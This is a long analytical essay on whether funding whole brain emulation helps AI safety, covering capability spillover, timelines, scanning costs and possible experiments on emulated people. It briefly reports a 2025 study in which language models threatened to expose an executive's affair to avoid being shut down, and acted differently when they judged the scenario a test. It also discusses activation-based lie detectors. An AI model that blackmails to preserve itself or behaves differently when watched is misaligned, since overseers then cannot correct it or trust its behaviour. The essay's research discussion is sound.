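A recent critic of emulation research takes the argument further. The critic accepts that a true human emulation would be enormously valuable, since an emulated person would have human values and might be able to end the danger from AGI, but argues that partial progress is harmful, whether it solves 5% of the problem or 95%. On this view, only a project that achieves a complete emulation does any good, and very few projects get that far.

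The critic uses "partial brain emulation" to mean anything that reproduces some feature that makes human brains powerful, even if it cannot speak, think or learn. An accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron would count, and so would the tools and knowledge needed to make one.

An emulation has to reproduce many features of the brain, and some are much harder to observe than others. Deep regions are harder to reach than the surface, rare cell types are harder to study than common ones, and changes over days are harder to follow than changes over milliseconds. Researchers will therefore solve some parts of the problem years before others. If the early results can't do anything impressive, the project is still far from an emulation, but if they can, AI developers will want them. Developers have far more money than emulation researchers and employ people to turn ideas about intelligence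 into working systems, so they could probably use a partial emulation before the researchers finished a complete one.

Gaps in the data make this worse. Suppose a team can measure how neurons fire but not how their connections change over several hours. The obvious remedy is to use machine learning to train a substitute for the missing learning rules until the whole model performs well. But it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to train it to match a human in the ways that matter. The critic imagines a model that behaves just like a person for 30 seconds, then slowly drifts from human behavior as the substitute rules change its connections. The team would have lost much of its reason for trusting the emulation, and would have shown AI companies how to turn an incomplete brain model into something more capable and less human.

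The critic thinks it implausible that a team could keep its partial results secret until it had finished, because the project would need many kinds of specialist for many years. Even rumours would help rivals, since just knowing that a method works is useful.

A team might try to copy a brain without learning anything general about brains. If it had a scanner that recorded every atom, it could run the resulting emulation and, if that failed, disband without publishing anything. The critic calls this coherent but impractical, because every serious proposal for reducing the computation emulation needs relies on understanding which details matter and leaving out the rest. An alignment researcher who disagrees with the critic about much else agrees, pointing out that a modern computer can't simulate the circuits of even Pong, a 1972 video game, transistor by transistor in real time. If they are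 right, Sandberg and Bostrom's hope of building an emulation without understanding intelligence offers little protection against coupling.

A frozen emulation would leave out the brain's learning rules, which are probably what AI developers would most want, but it would also be nearly useless for safety research. The critic compares a person who lasts a minute to a language model, which we already have.

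One supporter of emulation would start with flies, then move to mice and small primates. An emulated mouse seems unlikely to take over the world however long it runs. A critic replies that someone else could take the mouse model, make its cortex many times larger and train it on whatever they liked. The supporter would still rather face an enlarged chimpanzee than an enlarged language model, because he expects the chimpanzee to be better aligned. That comparison doesn't help much, since a company that took the model could remove whatever made the chimpanzee sociable.

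A harder objection to answer is that AI companies don't need the help. Their systems already improve quickly without any brain data, so a leak might make little difference. The critic replies that people want emulations because they think a human brain can do something important that AI still can't. If they are wrong, an emulation adds little, but if they are right, an emulation project must at some point put that ability into a computer for the first time, almost certainly before it has a complete and trustworthy person.

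This is the strongest part of the critic's case, but it requires that other people can separate the ability from the rest of the model. Engineers can read every activation inside a language model and still have no theory of intelligence, and a model of billions of neurons might be just as hard to understand. A company could copy the model and train it without understanding it, but that would be an expensive way to improve AI if a single human-scale model needs tens of thousands of chips. Compact discoveries are the most dangerous, such as a learning rule that fits on a page and works on ordinary hardware.

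### The dispute over mapping human drives

The alignment researcher who raised the example of Pong agrees that a project aiming at human emulation is probably harmful by default. He makes an exception for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, because he thinks it would reveal much more about human motives than about human intelligence.

He divides the brain into two systems. The cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would like to copy. Innate drives come from a separate "steering subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He describes this subsystem as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons with odd, specific functions, such as tracking loneliness. Some of these groups must help make people capable of kindness, and an AI that learned under similar drives might be kind too.

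Neuroscientists currently work out the function of about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. A connectome would help researchers decide which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain what each one does.

He expects the same map to reveal little new about the cortex. Scientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and already have the MICrONS map. Because cortical tissue is so repetitive, small laboratories can learn how it works from small samples. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it shows much more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns.

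His argument is also partly economic. A learning AI needs a way to pursue goals and something that sets them, such as a reward function, which scores how well the AI is doing. Companies must work out how to make an AI pursue goals in order to build AGI, so somebody will publish that work regardless of what safety researchers do. But companies can build AGI without working out how to give it humane goals, so nobody will do that work unless people concerned about safety push for it.

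The critic replies that a project to emulate people would have to map the cortex along with everything else, and might add measurements that MICrONS lacks. Human cortex may also hold useful surprises that mouse cortex doesn't. The critic is also suspicious because AI safety researchers have often accepted a little acceleration in exchange for progress on safety, and the critic thinks this trade has gone badly. Some such trades may be good, but the critic thinks funders can't tell which ones, and so should fund other work.

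They also disagree about whether knowing the brain's drives would solve the right problem. The critic thinks alignment requires understanding how a mind's values hold up as the mind learns, reflects and changes itself, and that nobody can study this without studying the core of how intelligence works. On this view, research on drives would be safe largely because it doesn't address the main difficulty. The alignment researcher objects that no generation has solved this problem for its children, and that a good disposition is the most anyone can hope to pass on. The critic replies that children share our values because they are human, which an AI built from scratch would not be.

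This dispute rests on a disagreement about timelines. The critic thinks AGI is probably more than 20 years away and hopes that treaties and social pressure could delay it further. The critic, who admits the numbers are rough, wouldn't shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. The alignment researcher thinks AGI is more likely than not within 20 years, and that nobody will stop basic AI research everywhere. A bare human connectome might arrive in 2040 or 2050 and then take years to understand, so he wants the slow work to begin now.

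On connectomics, the alignment researcher has the better argument if the project concentrates on the brain regions behind innate drives. A map of the hypothalamus contains little that an AI company could use to make a system more capable. His argument is weaker for a map of a whole human brain, most of which has nothing to do with innate drives.

### The argument that earlier emulation is safer

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that it would generally be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because computers would be slower and the effects more gradual. This sounds like the opposite of the workshop's conclusion.

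Suppose the first emulation needs 20,000 chips and the company that makes it owns 100,000. The company can run five emulated people, and everyone else has years to get used to them while hardware improves. If the software instead arrives only after chips have become a thousand times better, the company could use the same number of chips to run 5,000 emulated people on the first day, or fewer at much higher speed. Laws and institutions would then have no time to adapt.

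Eckersley and Sandberg also think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. Presumably a stock of finished scans would allow many different people to be emulated as soon as the modelling worked, instead of copies of one person. They consider this prediction weaker than the one about hardware and more dependent on the scenario.

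The risk from emulation also depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processors effectively. If processing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, since a thief could run emulated workers or soldiers on other people's machines. Open methods would make emulation safer if computers are secure, but might make it more dangerous if they are hopelessly insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg lean towards optimism about security, and tentatively favour developing emulation with open science and free software.

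Much of the conflict with the critics arises because the two sides are comparing different things. Eckersley and Sandberg compare an early emulation with a late one. The workshop participants and the recent critic mostly worry about AI that might appear before any emulation does. Slow computers would not prevent that, and if brain-inspired AI needs less computing power than a full emulation, it could run on hardware still too weak to emulate a person.

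Publishing every scan and line of code would let outsiders check an emulation project and stop one group from monopolising the technology, but it would also give AI companies each partial result as soon as it existed. Whether the project should publish everything depends on which its researchers fear more, a monopoly on emulated people or brain-inspired AI.

### How much the spillover matters now

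When Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence*, brain-inspired AI could plausibly have arrived first. Since then, AI built from scratch has pulled far ahead, and it owes very little to recent neuroscience. A 2026 review of 20 major innovations in deep learning found a strong influence from neuroscience in only two, the original idea of a neural network (1958) and convolutional networks (1989), which process images. It found a weak link in five more and none in the remaining 13, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

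Some of the weak links between neuroscience and AI may even be cases where the idea appeared in AI first. In temporal-difference learning, which is often cited as an idea from the brain, a system learns from errors in its own predictions of reward. Richard Sutton developed it in 1988 from behavioural psychology and a branch of mathematics. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons behave in a similar way.

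The same reviewer used this record to estimate how far \$100 million of emulation funding would bring AGI forward. Let $f$ be the fraction of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, $B$ the world's yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and $S$ the new funding. If AGI would otherwise take $T$ years, neuroscience saves about $fT$ years, and the new funding makes up about $S/(BT)$ of the spending over that time. The acceleration is therefore

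$$fT \times \frac{S}{BT} = \frac{fS}{B},$$

so the length of the wait cancels out. The central estimate sets $f$ at 3% and $S/B$ at 7%, which gives 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high one about four.

These numbers are rough, and the reviewer worked them out with the help of a language model. One part of the calculation puts $B$ at \$1–2 billion a year and another puts it at \$2–4 billion, which would halve the answer. A more serious weakness is the assumption that emulation research helps AI no more per dollar than other computational neuroscience does. The critic would say it helps far more, because it aims directly at the mechanisms of intelligence. If it helped ten times as much, the answer would still be only about eight days.

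For a larger project, such as the X-ray imaging of a human brain that davidad estimated at \$3 billion, the formula gives a little over three weeks. This figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare breakthroughs. The reviewer considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies some missing insight and brings AGI forward by five years. The expected speed-up is then one year per decade, which gives the high value of $f$, 10%. In that case, a small part of the money spent on emulation might do a great deal of harm, while most of it would do none.

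The critic argues that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far because neuroscience hasn't got very far, so the historical record doesn't matter much. A team on the verge of emulating a human brain would know things that nobody knows today. Some investors evidently expect AI to gain more from the study of brains. According to the critic, the company Flourish has \$500 million to look for the brain's core algorithm, and another group, Astera Neuro, has similar plans and funding. The existence of such groups weakens the case against emulation research in one respect. If one of them had already discovered how the cortex learns but had not yet used it to build AGI, an emulation project would have few dangerous secrets left to reveal, and the critic allows that a race to finish an emulation might then make sense.

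Some people have become more interested in emulation because they expect AGI soon. The Foresight Institute reported in its announcement of the *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) that shorter forecasts had led some to ask whether developing neurotechnology much faster could produce human-like software before unaligned AGI. In the inequality above, they are betting that $a$ is large. If human emulation is decades away, as most forecasters expect, $a$ is close to zero for any ordinary amount of funding. But $b$ is small too, because brain-inspired AI would also have to overtake AI built from scratch.

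Both numbers would grow if progress in AI stalled, or if governments agreed on a long pause. Emulation would then have time to arrive first, and one supporter thinks funding it would be the safest thing to do after a ban on AGI research. But a leaked learning rule would also do the most damage during a pause, because regulators can watch large data centres much more easily than they can stop someone from testing a published idea about the cortex on a modest computer.

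## The case that emulations would come too late to help

The person who calculated that \$100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day also thinks the research would do almost no good. In a 2026 memo, they argue that human emulation will arrive after AGI, when AI will already be better than emulated people at nearly all intellectual work. If so, it hardly matters whether emulated researchers would be trustworthy, because they won't exist when people need them.

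### When each technology might arrive

Few people have put a date on human emulation. Anders Sandberg's median estimate is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* Schons thinks researchers could build a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about \$1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. Costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could push it to nearly 2100.

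Emulations useful for AI safety may arrive even later than these dates. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. But copying a trusted AI researcher would require that researcher's own memories and character. The sceptic also suspects that Schons is describing a frozen emulation, though Schons lists plasticity among the things an emulation must include.

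*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) gives indirect evidence on whether emulations would arrive before AGI. It surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience at all (a median of 88%), but gave them only a 15% chance of being the first such system to exist, compared with 50% for machine-learning systems. One respondent pointed to the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and fell short of its ambitions. The 15% probably overstates the chance that emulation precedes AGI, since AGI could arrive first without being conscious. Separately, 89% of the experts thought conscious computers of any kind were unlikely to come before AGI.

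Forecasts of AGI are more numerous and mostly earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. The most distant dates come from a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Neither date is very stable. The medians in a survey one year earlier were 2060 and 2164, and a change in a question's wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

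A crude calculation shows how much the choice of forecast matters. Suppose AGI and emulation each have a constant yearly chance of arriving, and let $m_A$ and $m_E$ be the median waits for them. The chance that emulation comes first is then

$$\frac{m_A}{m_A + m_E}.$$

Sandberg's median makes $m_E$ 38 years. Emulation then has a 19% chance of coming first if the median for AGI is 2035, and a 36% chance if it is 2047. Both figures are too high, because the formula allows a human emulation to appear next year. Of the three dates, only 2116 makes emulation more likely to come first, at 70%, but that date includes the time employers would take to replace their workers, and AI could transform research long before then.

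### Why scanning a brain takes so long

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, and telling its synapses apart requires a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, the number of image points would be

$$\frac{1.2\times 10^{-3}\ \text{m}^3}{(10^{-8}\ \text{m})^3} = 1.2\times 10^{21}.$$

At one byte per point, that is over a billion terabytes of images. The finished description of the brain would take up only a few millionths of this, but nobody can extract it without first collecting the images. Even after compressing the images a hundredfold, a project would pay about \$2.4 billion a year to store them at ordinary cloud prices.

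A microscope-year is the work one microscope does by running non-stop for a year. Schons cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, which estimated that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years. The sceptic assumes the 20 microscopes would take four years, which is 80 microscope-years, and multiplies by 2,400 because a human brain is that many times larger. The table gives the sceptic's estimates for each method.

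| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | Shows shapes but cannot tell most proteins apart |
| Expansion microscopy, best existing system | 900,000 | Slow optics |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | Nobody has yet combined the two at this resolution |
| X-ray imaging | Millions, at present speeds | Tried only on specks of tissue |

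Expansion microscopy, davidad's tissue-swelling method, uses ordinary light. The best existing system images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. Another type of microscope collects images 56 times faster, though not yet sharply enough. If engineers could combine the two, the microscopes needed to scan a brain would cost about \$4 billion, compared with around \$100 billion for electron microscopy.

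To finish in one year, the project would need 16,000 of these microscopes, and manufacturers currently make a few hundred comparable ones a year. It would also need 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers to cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks and take each block through four or five days of soaking, swelling, staining and imaging. More workers and machines would shorten the project, but the chemistry would still take at least several weeks.

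These figures are very uncertain. Davidad's estimate for expansion microscopy comes to about six million microscope-years, nearly 400 times the sceptic's, mainly because he assumed much slower microscopes. For X-rays, davidad's estimate is lower than the sceptic's, because he assumed purpose-built equipment while the sceptic extrapolates from today's equipment.

Tracing the neurons in the images has cost even more than taking the images. Experts spent over three and a half hours correcting the tracing of each neuron in the largest human sample. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a recent AI tool from Google, cuts this kind of work about 80-fold, which would still leave a year of full-time work for about two million people. He calculates that the full cost of a human connectome must fall to one cent per neuron for the total to be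 \$1 billion. For rodents, this correction alone now costs about \$1,000 per neuron.

Schons also estimates, by extrapolating from the mouse, that the first human connectome would cost about \$100 billion at current equipment prices. He expects an entire human emulation to cost less than that in the late 2040s, so his forecast depends on prices falling a long way.

### The delay after AGI

Suppose superhuman AI arrived tomorrow and its owners wanted a human emulation as soon as possible. The AI could take over the tracing and design all the experiments, but neurons in a dish would grow no faster. The sceptic therefore expects emulation to lag behind AGI by at least six months, and probably by more than a year.

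Researchers would first study plasticity by growing neurons of a known type, stimulating them in a known way, waiting, and then destroying them to see which molecules had changed. Each batch takes 1 to 3 months to mature. Researchers would need at least one batch to work out the rules of plasticity and another to check them, unless simulations can replace the first. The sceptic allows 3 to 12 months for this stage.

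Next, they would scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with that of real mice, which would take two to four months. Skipping this test would be reckless, because scanning destroys the brain and a team that later found it had failed to record an important molecule could not scan that brain again. The human scan would take another two to four months.

These stages add up to between 7 and 20 months. The sceptic's minimum of six months presumably assumes that some of them overlap. It also assumes about \$10 billion of equipment, simulations that mostly work and no failed attempts. A careful team would probably test the method on monkeys too. It would then want to watch the first emulated person for months before trusting them with anything important, because errors in plasticity show up slowly.

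The plasticity stage could easily take longer than the sceptic assumes. Nobody has worked out the complete learning rules for even one type of neuron, so nobody knows how many measurements are needed. A million measurements would cost about \$100 million, and a hundred million would cost \$5–10 billion.

Simulation could also make this stage much shorter. Simulating ten seconds of one chain of reactions in a single dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron that receives a signal, now takes about 2,400 processor-hours. A simulation long and detailed enough to replace a laboratory measurement would cost \$20,000 to \$2 million, while the measurement itself costs \$30–100. But a superhuman AI might find far cheaper ways to run the simulation, though it cannot do the same for cell growth.

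The sceptic also doubts that such an AI could invent a fundamentally better way to scan. Existing methods for living brains are either far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep, and no known signal could carry petabytes of detail out of a living brain without damaging it. This physical argument is reasonable, but the sceptic admits they didn't look very hard for alternatives. It is also hard to predict what a superhuman AI cannot invent, so the minimum of six months is less certain than the claim that emulation will come second.

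A one-year delay matters because AI would presumably keep improving during it. Brains evolved under tight physical limits. Their signals are slow, and much of their activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. An accurate emulation would have the same limits and cost far more to run than an AI doing the same work. The sceptic concludes that emulated people would be useful only for tasks that need a particular person, for instance because of that person's values.

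Some supporters want to make emulated people more intelligent until they could compete with AI. For that to work, everyone else would have to stop improving AI in the meantime, even though AI would be more capable and easier to improve. The sceptic thinks this would require a worldwide moratorium.

### What early funding is worth if there is a moratorium

The sceptic thinks that funding emulation research before AGI could matter much only if AI were already good enough to help build emulations, governments had agreed not to make it more capable, and that agreement might collapse before the first emulated person was ready. Early research might then speed up emulation just enough for that person to be ready before the collapse.

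The sceptic first estimates how much time an extra \$100 million would save. If AGI is ten years away, the sceptic supposes that the whole field will spend \$600 million by then and that its results will shorten the later work by two months. The extra \$100 million would be about 15% of the total, so it would save 0.3 months. If AGI is 20 years away, the field saves three months, but the \$100 million is only 3% of the spending, so it saves 0.1 months. The sceptic uses the 0.3-month estimate in the rest of the calculation.

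Now suppose the moratorium has a constant monthly chance $h$ of collapsing, and that building an emulation takes $T$ months. The chance that the moratorium lasts until the emulation is ready is $e^{-hT}$. Finishing $\Delta$ months sooner raises this chance by

$$e^{-h(T-\Delta)} - e^{-hT} \approx h\Delta\, e^{-hT}.$$

If the moratorium is very fragile, it collapses before the emulation is ready anyway. If it is very stable, the emulation arrives in time without help. The gain is largest when $h = 1/T$, so that the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the work. With $T = 12$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, the largest gain is

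$$\frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Since the timing is unlikely to be so convenient, the sceptic reduces this to 0.3%.

The remaining numbers are guesses. The sceptic gives a 10% chance that emulated people would offer some safety benefit that nothing cheaper could, and a 10% chance that international politics would then permit a moratorium. If both hold, having emulated people before the moratorium collapses would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by ten percentage points. That is 1,000 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. The \$100 million therefore buys

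$$0.3\% \times 10\% \times 10\% \times 1000 = 0.03\ \text{basis points},$$

or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. In other words, \$100 million lowers the chance of catastrophe by three in a million.

The sceptic expects sharply diminishing returns. The first \$10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much as \$100 million would, at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. The sceptic thinks a \$10 million grant might be worthwhile. Spending \$1 billion would save only half a month, at 0.05 basis points per billion.

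Unless the moratorium is very fragile, its stability matters fairly little. One that lasts five years on average gives a gain of 0.4%, and one that lasts ten years gives 0.2%, both close to the sceptic's 0.3%. The two 10% guesses matter much more. Raising each to 50% would make the result 25 times larger, and no evidence in the memo rules out those higher values.

The time saved is the easiest number to challenge. The sceptic says that working out the rules of plasticity is the main bottleneck after AGI and that researchers can't usefully do it in advance. But by the sceptic's own estimates, \$100 million would pay for a million measurements, which might be enough if researchers can study each type of neuron separately. Having those results ready could save several months. Saving three months would raise the largest gain from 0.9% to about 10%, and the final result to roughly 3.5 basis points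 per billion. The sceptic could reply that researchers don't yet know which measurements to make, and that a superhuman AI would choose better ones. Still, the slow growth of neurons is the main reason to expect a delay, so it seems odd to assume that growing them early would save almost no time.

### What might change the order

A moratorium could also begin before AGI exists. Building emulations would then take decades instead of 12 months, because no superhuman AI would be available to help. In a hypothetical case, emulation needs 25 years, the moratorium lasts 25 years on average, and \$1 billion brings emulation forward by two years. The spending then raises the chance of finishing before the moratorium ends by about 3 percentage points. With the sceptic's other numbers unchanged, the benefit is 0.3 basis points, which is six times the sceptic's estimate but still very small. A funder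 who waited until the moratorium had started would no longer have to discount for the estimated 10% chance of one happening, so the expected benefit would be ten times as large. This favours maintaining a small field now and spending heavily only if a long moratorium happens.

Much larger funding, like that assumed in davidad's moonshot, might bring emulation sooner without a moratorium. The sceptic accepts that spending on the scale of the AI industry, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, would make emulation arrive much sooner. But the field now spends perhaps tens of millions a year and could not absorb even \$1 billion quickly, because new laboratories need trained people. If AGI is less than five years away, the sceptic expects extra money to be practically no help.

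AI could also speed up neuroscience before it reaches AGI, and already has to some extent. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust expected a mouse connectome to take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars. Schons now thinks it would take about five years and \$100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and PATHFINDER. He once considered human emulation absurd but now expects it within a few decades. However, he doubts that AI will speed up the whole project as much, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If half of a 25-year project is laboratory work that AI can't speed up, the project would still take over 12 years even if AI did the rest instantly. An AI able to do the rest would also already be close to AGI. Faster neuroscience would therefore narrow the gap between AGI and emulation, but AGI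 would probably still come first.

Slower AI progress is the more likely way for emulations to arrive in time. If current methods stalled and AGI took until the 2070s, emulated people arriving at Sandberg's median date would still have some years to prepare for it. Tracing neurons cheaply depends on better AI, so a stall would also delay emulation, but probably by less than it delayed AGI. Supporters who rely on a stall have to expect AGI much later than prediction markets indicate, and later than the median researcher expected in 2023.

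## What tests on an emulated person could show about AI

If AI progress stalls and a human emulation arrives in time, researchers could experiment on the emulated person as well as employ them. Some supporters hope the results would help predict how advanced AI will behave. Emulations and AI systems are both software, so researchers can copy them, restart them, record everything that happens inside them and perhaps make them more capable. But evolution, upbringing and culture shaped the emulated person's goals, while an AI system gets its goals from training.

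A finding about an emulated person is likely to apply to AI if it depends on traits the two share, and unlikely to if it depends on the person's human origins. Tests on an emulated person could therefore help show whether a mind's values survive copying, enhancement and gaining power, whether full access to a mind makes its lies detectable, and how copies of one mind cooperate. They could show very little about which goals training produces in a system with no human origins, or about how a system far more capable than any human would act.

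### What restarting adds to an experiment

Salamon wanted to restart emulated people from a saved state to find out which jobs suit them. Researchers could use the same method to compare two runs that start from the same state and differ in one chosen way. Suppose they want to know whether a chance to seize power makes someone less honest. They save the emulated person's state, offer the chance in one run and an ordinary task in the other, and compare how honest the person is in each. The person starts both runs with the same upbringing, mood and recent memories, so none of these can explain a difference in honesty.

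A single pair of runs is still not enough. Small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, so a slightly different sentence from the interviewer might change the whole conversation. Researchers would have to repeat both conditions many times, with small random variations, and average the results. Restarting the emulation makes this easy, and researchers might be tempted to run one person thousands of times and report a very precise result.

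That precision would be misleading if the researchers wanted to learn about people in general. Let $\mu$ be the average drop in honesty among all people. Person $i$ differs from this average by $a_i$, and run $j$ of that person differs by a further $e_{ij}$. Let $B$ be the variance of $a_i$, which measures how much people differ from one another, and $W$ the variance of $e_{ij}$, which measures how much one person's runs differ. If researchers run $m$ people $k$ times each, the variance of their overall average is

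$$\frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}.$$

Extra runs shrink only the second term. The table takes $B = 0.6$ and $W = 0.4$ and divides 1,000 runs in different ways.

| People | Runs of each | Variance of the average | Typical error (its square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.6004 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0604 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0064 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.03 |

With 100 people the variance is over 90 times smaller than with one, for the same number of runs. Running the one person a million times would only lower the variance from 0.6004 to 0.6000004. But each extra person means destroying and scanning another brain, and at 16,000 microscope-years per scan, 100 people would take 1.6 million microscope-years. The first volunteers would also be unusual. If the organisers follow the advice to pick benevolent people with little interest in power, tests on them will probably understate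 how power affects other people.

One person is enough if the question is only about that person. An employer who plans to hire 10,000 copies of one engineer needs to know how that engineer behaves, and $B$ doesn't matter. But for predictions about AI, even 1,000 people may not be enough. If the effect in AI systems differs from the human average by some amount $\delta$, the expected squared error is

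$$\delta^2 + \frac{B}{m} + \frac{W}{mk},$$

and no number of people or runs reduces $\delta$. Nobody can estimate $\delta$ without testing AI systems too.

### Whether values survive copying, enhancement and power

To study copying, researchers could start two copies from one saved state, let them live separately for some months of subjective time, and then give both the same moral choices. A comment on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that, in a similar case, some people's copies would be sentimental enough about their original to serve that person faithfully. But it predicts that a copy made only once would drift from the original's state of mind and have to keep studying the original to know what they wanted. The usual scanning methods destroy the original brain, so researchers would have to compare the copies with each other.

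Researchers would also need to know how much people's answers change anyway. In 2024, Park and colleagues gave about 1,000 Americans the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and the participants matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time. If two copies of a person disagree on a fifth of the questions, they may differ no more than one person's answers would over two weeks.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how someone might enhance emulated people. They could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. They could also alter the software to imitate drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive.

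Shulman has in mind firms that want better workers, but the procedure would also make a good safety experiment because it resembles AI training. Both select for performance and leave other traits free to change. Researchers could measure honesty in every generation and see whether it fell as performance rose.

A good result would be easier to interpret than a bad one. If an emulated person kept their values through ten generations of enhancement, this would show that at least one kind of mind can become much more capable without losing its values, though AI developers still wouldn't know whether their own systems could. If the person's values collapsed, the cause might be the way the brain is built, since its functions are so entangled that a change that improves memory may also disturb emotion. An AI system might not have this weakness, or might have a worse form of it.

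Power is the hardest of the three to test, because the researchers would have to fake it. Language models can behave very differently when they conclude that a situation is fake. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 16 models access to the e-mail of a fictional company. In one scenario, the e-mails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to expose him in 96% of runs. In another version, the researchers told the model to consider first whether the scenario was a test. It made the threat in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in under 7% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

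An emulated person would probably be even more suspicious, because no restart can take them back to before they volunteered for the scan.

### Whether full access exposes a lie

Shulman thinks testers could get a clear picture of an emulated person's loyalties by combining psychological tests and staged situations with direct observation of the running software. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) also expect that outsiders could read an emulated person's memories and mental states comparatively easily, since every neuron's activity would be available. But they concede in the same paper that nobody can yet decode nerve impulses in general, which limits what testers could learn from even a complete recording of a brain.

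Restarting the emulation would make its activity easier to interpret. Researchers could show the emulated person a card, ask them to name it truthfully in half the runs and lie in the other half, and look for activity that appears only when the person lies. The researchers would know which answers were false and have thousands of examples from one brain in nearly the same state, which no experiment on biological people comes close to providing.

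Researchers can already do the same with language models. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple detector on the internal activity of a model they had instructed to be honest or dishonest. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the detector caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests.

Even a detector this accurate raises mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one statement in 1,000 is a lie, and the detector catches 95% of lies but also flags 1% of true statements. Among 100,000 statements, it catches 95 of the 100 lies and raises 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven points to a real lie. A supervisor could use the alarms to decide which statements to investigate, but not as proof that someone lied.

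Tests of a lie detector on an emulated person could show whether a detector built from lies told on request also catches lies that the subject chooses to tell, and whether it still works once the subject knows about it and tries to beat it. The answers might carry over to AI systems, although the detector itself would not, because the activity of particular neurons in a person's cortex has no counterpart in a language model. An emulated person would be a good subject for these tests because people lie for reasons that researchers understand, and can often explain afterwards why they lied. If emulated people learned to beat a detector that had complete access to their brains, AI developers would have a reason not to rely on such a detector alone.

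### How copies cooperate

Shulman's main subject is the "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He starts by noting that human output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. A firm could save an emulated worker at their most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs of under an hour. For longer jobs, the firm could save a new state after the worker had learned what the job required, then split the remaining work into short pieces.

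The method works only if the copies accept deletion, because those who care about their own survival would rather escape. Shulman argues that enough people might accept being deleted. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deletion as no worse than forgetting a night out. Others might accept death for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if another copy could take up their projects.

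If emulated workers are cheap to copy, employers will keep making more of them until wages barely cover the cost of the hardware. At that point, even a small productivity advantage lets one group outbid all the others for computers. Shulman concludes that this competition could let superorganisms dominate an unregulated market. Countries that banned them might lose to countries that didn't, economically or in war. A war that destroyed 90% of a superorganism's members would matter little to it if it could replace them afterwards, so it could threaten rivals with a war they could not accept.

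Superorganisms would also be unusually stable. Copies' values would normally diverge as they had different experiences, but members could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed much. A government could then staff its army and police with billions of copies who all held the same views. Shulman recognizes that this could produce a permanent tyranny, but it could also make treaties enforceable. Two hostile countries could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's computers, restrict the inspectors to short public messages that leave no room for codes, and regularly restore them to an earlier state so that they couldn't take secrets home.

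The paper is theoretical and contains no data on how copies behave. Some of its assumptions would be easy to test on an emulated person, if such tests were permissible. The most important is that someone who accepts deletion in advance will still accept it when it is about to happen. The volunteer agrees before the copying and expects to live on, which the copy can't expect at the end of the hour. Researchers could also test whether one copy would report another's wrongdoing, and how quickly its willingness to do so changed as their experiences diverged.

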